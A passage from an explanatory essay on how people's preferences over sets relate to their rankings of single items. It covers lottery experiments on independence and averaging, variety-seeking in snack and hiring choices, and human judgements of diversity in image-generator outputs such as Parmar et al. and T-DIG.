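| Independence, adding a worse prize | {20} over {20, 18}, but {20, 18, 1} over {20, 1} | 98% |
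| Independence, adding a better prize | {4, 3} over {3}, but {35, 3} over {35, 4, 3} | 52% |
| Neutrality | {15, 10} over {11}, but {24} over {25, 15} | 92% |
| Monotone consistency | {20, 2} over {20, 1}, but {20, 1} over {20, 2, 1} | 62% |

Uncertainty aversion did no better than neutrality. About 94% of people preferred €24 for certain to the gamble {25, 15}, but only 4% preferred €16 for certain to the same gamble. The certain prize ranked between the other two in both cases, so the distances between the prizes must have mattered.

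The violations of independence make sense if people treat unknown odds as roughly even, because ranking sets by their average also violates it. Independence was meant for people who don't make that assumption, and few people seem to fit that description.

Vrijdags designed most of the pairs to provoke violations, and for each condition she reports only the test that produced the most, so these rates don't measure how often people violate the conditions in ordinary choices. In a milder case from her full data, 89 of 101 participants chose {67, 49, 45} over {70, 50, 2} both times, and 74 still chose the first set both times after she added €5 and €1 to each set. So adding the same items to two sets doesn't always reverse people's preferences, but a rule that guarantees independence will make some predictions that nearly everyone contradicts.

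The evidence for transitivity is stronger. *From Uniform Expected Utility to Uniform Rank-Dependent Utility* (Vrijdags and Marchant, 2015) reports that most people's choices between sets were transitive in an earlier experiment by Vrijdags. Birnbaum's 2023 study of 220 people found a similar result for risky gambles, with a violation rate of about 3% after correcting for errors. These results are only weak evidence against the win-rate rule, which produces cycles for some collections of sets but not for most. The choice between {29, 3} and {28, 27, 2} is more direct evidence against it.

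### A liking for more possible outcomes

Averaging also fails to predict some preferences. About 46% of people preferred {35, 4, 3} to {35, 3}, although the first set averages €14 and the second €19. If they were ranking the sets by average worth, the step from €3 to €4 would have to be worth more to them than the step from €4 to €35. About 78% preferred {20, 3, 2}, which averages €8.33, to {20, 1}, which averages €10.50. Vrijdags suspects that some people like having more possible outcomes, as long as none is worse than the worst they already face.

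Vrijdags and Marchant tested this idea on 193 people. Anyone who averages must rank the combination of two non-overlapping sets between the two. In each of four tests, between 46% and 81.5% of people broke this rule. In one test, about two-thirds preferred {€94, €25} to {€45, €43, €32}, but liked the combined set of all five prizes better than either. The combined set averages €47.80, while {€94, €25} averages €59.50.

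Averaging did better on another test, which matters for groups of a fixed size. If two sets have the same number of members, adding the same prizes to both should not change which has the higher average. In each of four tests, between 19% and 35% of people violated this condition. For example, about a third preferred {€100, €9} to {€29, €27} but reversed their preference when €94, €93 and €92 were added to both sets. They may have done so because a €100 prize seems less special next to a €94 one.

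Vrijdags and Marchant propose a rule that weights each prize by its rank in the set. In their illustration, each prize has three times the weight of the next-best prize, so the weights are 3/4 and 1/4 for a pair, and 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13 for three prizes. With prizes at face value, the combined set scores about 77.2, {94, 25} scores 76.75 and {45, 43, 32} scores about 43.5, which matches the order most people chose.

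But they picked those weights to fit this case. The same weights give {20, 1} a score of 15.25 and {20, 3, 2} about 14.7, although most people preferred {20, 3, 2}. To match that preference, each prize would need about eight times the weight of the next. A developer who wanted to use the rule would have to learn each person's weights and the distances between items, and could learn neither from comparisons of single items.

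### Choosing several things at once

In the lotteries, people received only one prize. Other experiments let people keep everything they chose and compared choices made together with choices made one at a time.

In 1990 Itamar Simonson reported an experiment in which students chose from the same six snacks for each of three weekly class meetings. Of the students who chose all three snacks in advance, 64% picked three different ones, compared with 9% of those who chose each snack on the day.

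Someone with a fixed ranking of snacks and responsive preferences would take their favourite three times in either case. Simonson argued that people choose a mixture as insurance because they are unsure what they will want in two weeks. This is close to Kreps's preference for flexibility, except that the students had to commit to a snack for each week instead of picking from the set later.

Daniel Read and George Loewenstein tested rival explanations in 1995. In one experiment, trick-or-treating children could choose between two kinds of chocolate bar. Every child who picked two bars at one house took one of each. Of the children who picked one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, 48% took one of each. Each child put both bars in the same bag to eat later, so uncertainty about future tastes can hardly explain the gap.

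Read and Loewenstein suggest two causes. People who choose in advance may imagine the occasions as closer together than they are, and so expect to tire of a snack they would happily eat again a week later. People may also treat choices made together as a single problem, and think it sensible to get some of each. Only the second fits the Halloween result well.

The extra variety has been called a diversification bias, which implies that the joint choices are mistaken. But the difference alone doesn't show which choices are wrong, since people may overestimate the benefit of variety when they choose everything at once or overlook it when they choose one item at a time. Neither group had to say which finished set was better, so these experiments show that the method of choosing affects what people choose, but they don't identify a lifting rule. A parent who picks four party games at once might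 choose a more varied list than they would want on the day.

### Hiring one person or a group

In 2020, Edward Chang, Erika Kirgios and colleagues found a similar gap in hiring and named it the isolated choice effect. In six preregistered experiments with 3,509 participants in total, people formed more gender-diverse groups when they selected several members than when they selected only one. Their evidence suggests that people pay less attention to diversity when they make a single selection.

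Attention may not be the whole explanation in real organisations, because a manager who hires five men at once has to explain the imbalance, while five managers who each hire one man may not. The experiments also compare different people who made different kinds of choice, so they can show that single selections produce a less diverse group on average, but not how any one participant would rank two complete groups.

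An annotator who judges one response at a time is much like someone filling a single vacancy. In Flanigan and Si's theorem, a concern for equal sharing cancels out because the annotator doesn't know what the system does elsewhere. The isolated choice effect suggests that people may simply not think about the rest of the group. If so, describing the other responses to annotators may not be enough, and they may have to judge the group of responses directly.

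### Which grid of images is more varied?

Image generators often display four or more pictures per prompt, and some researchers now ask people to compare whole grids. Parmar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation*, start with a large pool of candidate images and select the group with the highest value of

sum of quality scores + λ × sum of differences between pairs of images.

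One automatic measure scores how well each image matches the prompt, and another scores how different two images look. A pair's score is its total quality plus λ times the difference between its images, so λ sets how much quality to give up for variety. Suppose two images have quality scores of 0.9 each and a difference of 0.1, and a third has a quality of 0.7 and differs from both by 0.6. The two best images together score 1.8 + 0.1λ, while one of them with the third scores 1.6 + 0.6λ. The more varied pair scores higher if λ is above 0.4. Judgements of single images could supply the quality scores, but not λ.

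Parmar and colleagues collected 23,226 judgements from online workers, with three people judging each comparison. Workers judged variety by choosing the more varied of two sets of four images, and quality by choosing the better of two single images. The rival methods weaken the prompt's influence on the image, apply it during only part of generation, or push the images apart as they form. The table shows how often workers chose the new method.

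| Image model | Rival method | More varied set | Better single image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | Weaker prompt influence | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| | Influence for part of the process | 53.4% | 58.4% |
| | Pushing images apart | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | Pushing images apart | 55.5% | 62.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Weaker prompt influence | 76.8% | 80.8% |
| | Influence for part of the process | 58.1% | 57.9% |
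| | Pushing images apart | 78.9% | 85.9% |

The new method won on both questions in all seven comparisons. This is good evidence for the method, but it doesn't show how people trade variety against quality. If one set had been more varied and the other had contained better images, the workers would have picked a different set on each question, and they were not asked which set they would rather have. They also did not compare the method with ordinary independent sampling, which is what most users get.

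### Different users want different kinds of variety

A question about "variety" also doesn't specify what should vary. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) showed people images for the prompt "people sitting at a table with laptops and books". One person wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to be doing different things, and a third wanted people of different ethnicities. These three users could agree about the quality of each image and still rank the sets differently.

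The T-DIG system lets users say in their own words what should vary. A language model then writes several versions of the prompt, and an unmodified image generator turns each one into a picture. For the test set, 58 people used the system and supplied 405 pairs, each made up of a prompt and the kind of variation they wanted. In comparisons with each rival method, human raters judged T-DIG's images more varied in the requested way in 64–96% of cases.

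The comparison favours T-DIG, because none of the rival methods receives the user's request. A method given a request for different dog breeds should produce more breeds than one without it. Still, the win rates show that raters can recognise a particular kind of variety in a set. Isabela Albuquerque and colleagues took a similar approach in 2025, asking people about the variety of images in one named attribute at a time, such as the colour of apples. Such narrow questions probably make raters' answers more consistent, but the answers don't measure whether the variety is worth having.

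Khanuja and colleagues had to decide for themselves how to weigh diversity against other qualities when they trained the language model. Its reward adds a diversity score between 0 and 1 and subtracts twice the average amount by which images fall short of the usual match to the original prompt. If one image in a set of four falls short by 0.2, the penalty is 2 × 0.2/4 = 0.1, so a gain of 0.1 in diversity would make up for it. The reward also includes smaller penalties for long prompts and for images that score poorly on a model of human preferences. We can't tell from the raters' answers about variety whether these weights match what users want.

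The sessions that produced the test set provide a different kind of evidence, because each participant revised their images until they were satisfied with the whole set. Their acceptance reflects both the set's variety and its quality. But it shows only that the set was good enough to stop at, and some participants may have stopped because they were tired of revising.

### Judging the same images singly and together

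To find out which lifting rule people use for images, researchers would need each person's ranking of single images and their overall preferences between sets of those images. Parmar and colleagues came close by collecting judgements of both single images and sets generated by the same methods. But their question about sets concerned only variety, and they did not ask each worker to rank the images within a set.

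A direct test of responsiveness would be fairly simple. A rater ranks several images, then chooses between two sets of four that differ in only one image. In the first set, that image is the one the rater ranked higher, but it nearly copies another image in the set. In the second, it is ranked slightly lower but is quite different from the rest. A rater who prefers the second set violates responsiveness, and varying the gap in quality would show how much quality raters will give up for variety.

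The instructions would also have to say how the rater will use the images, as Vrijdags did for her lotteries.
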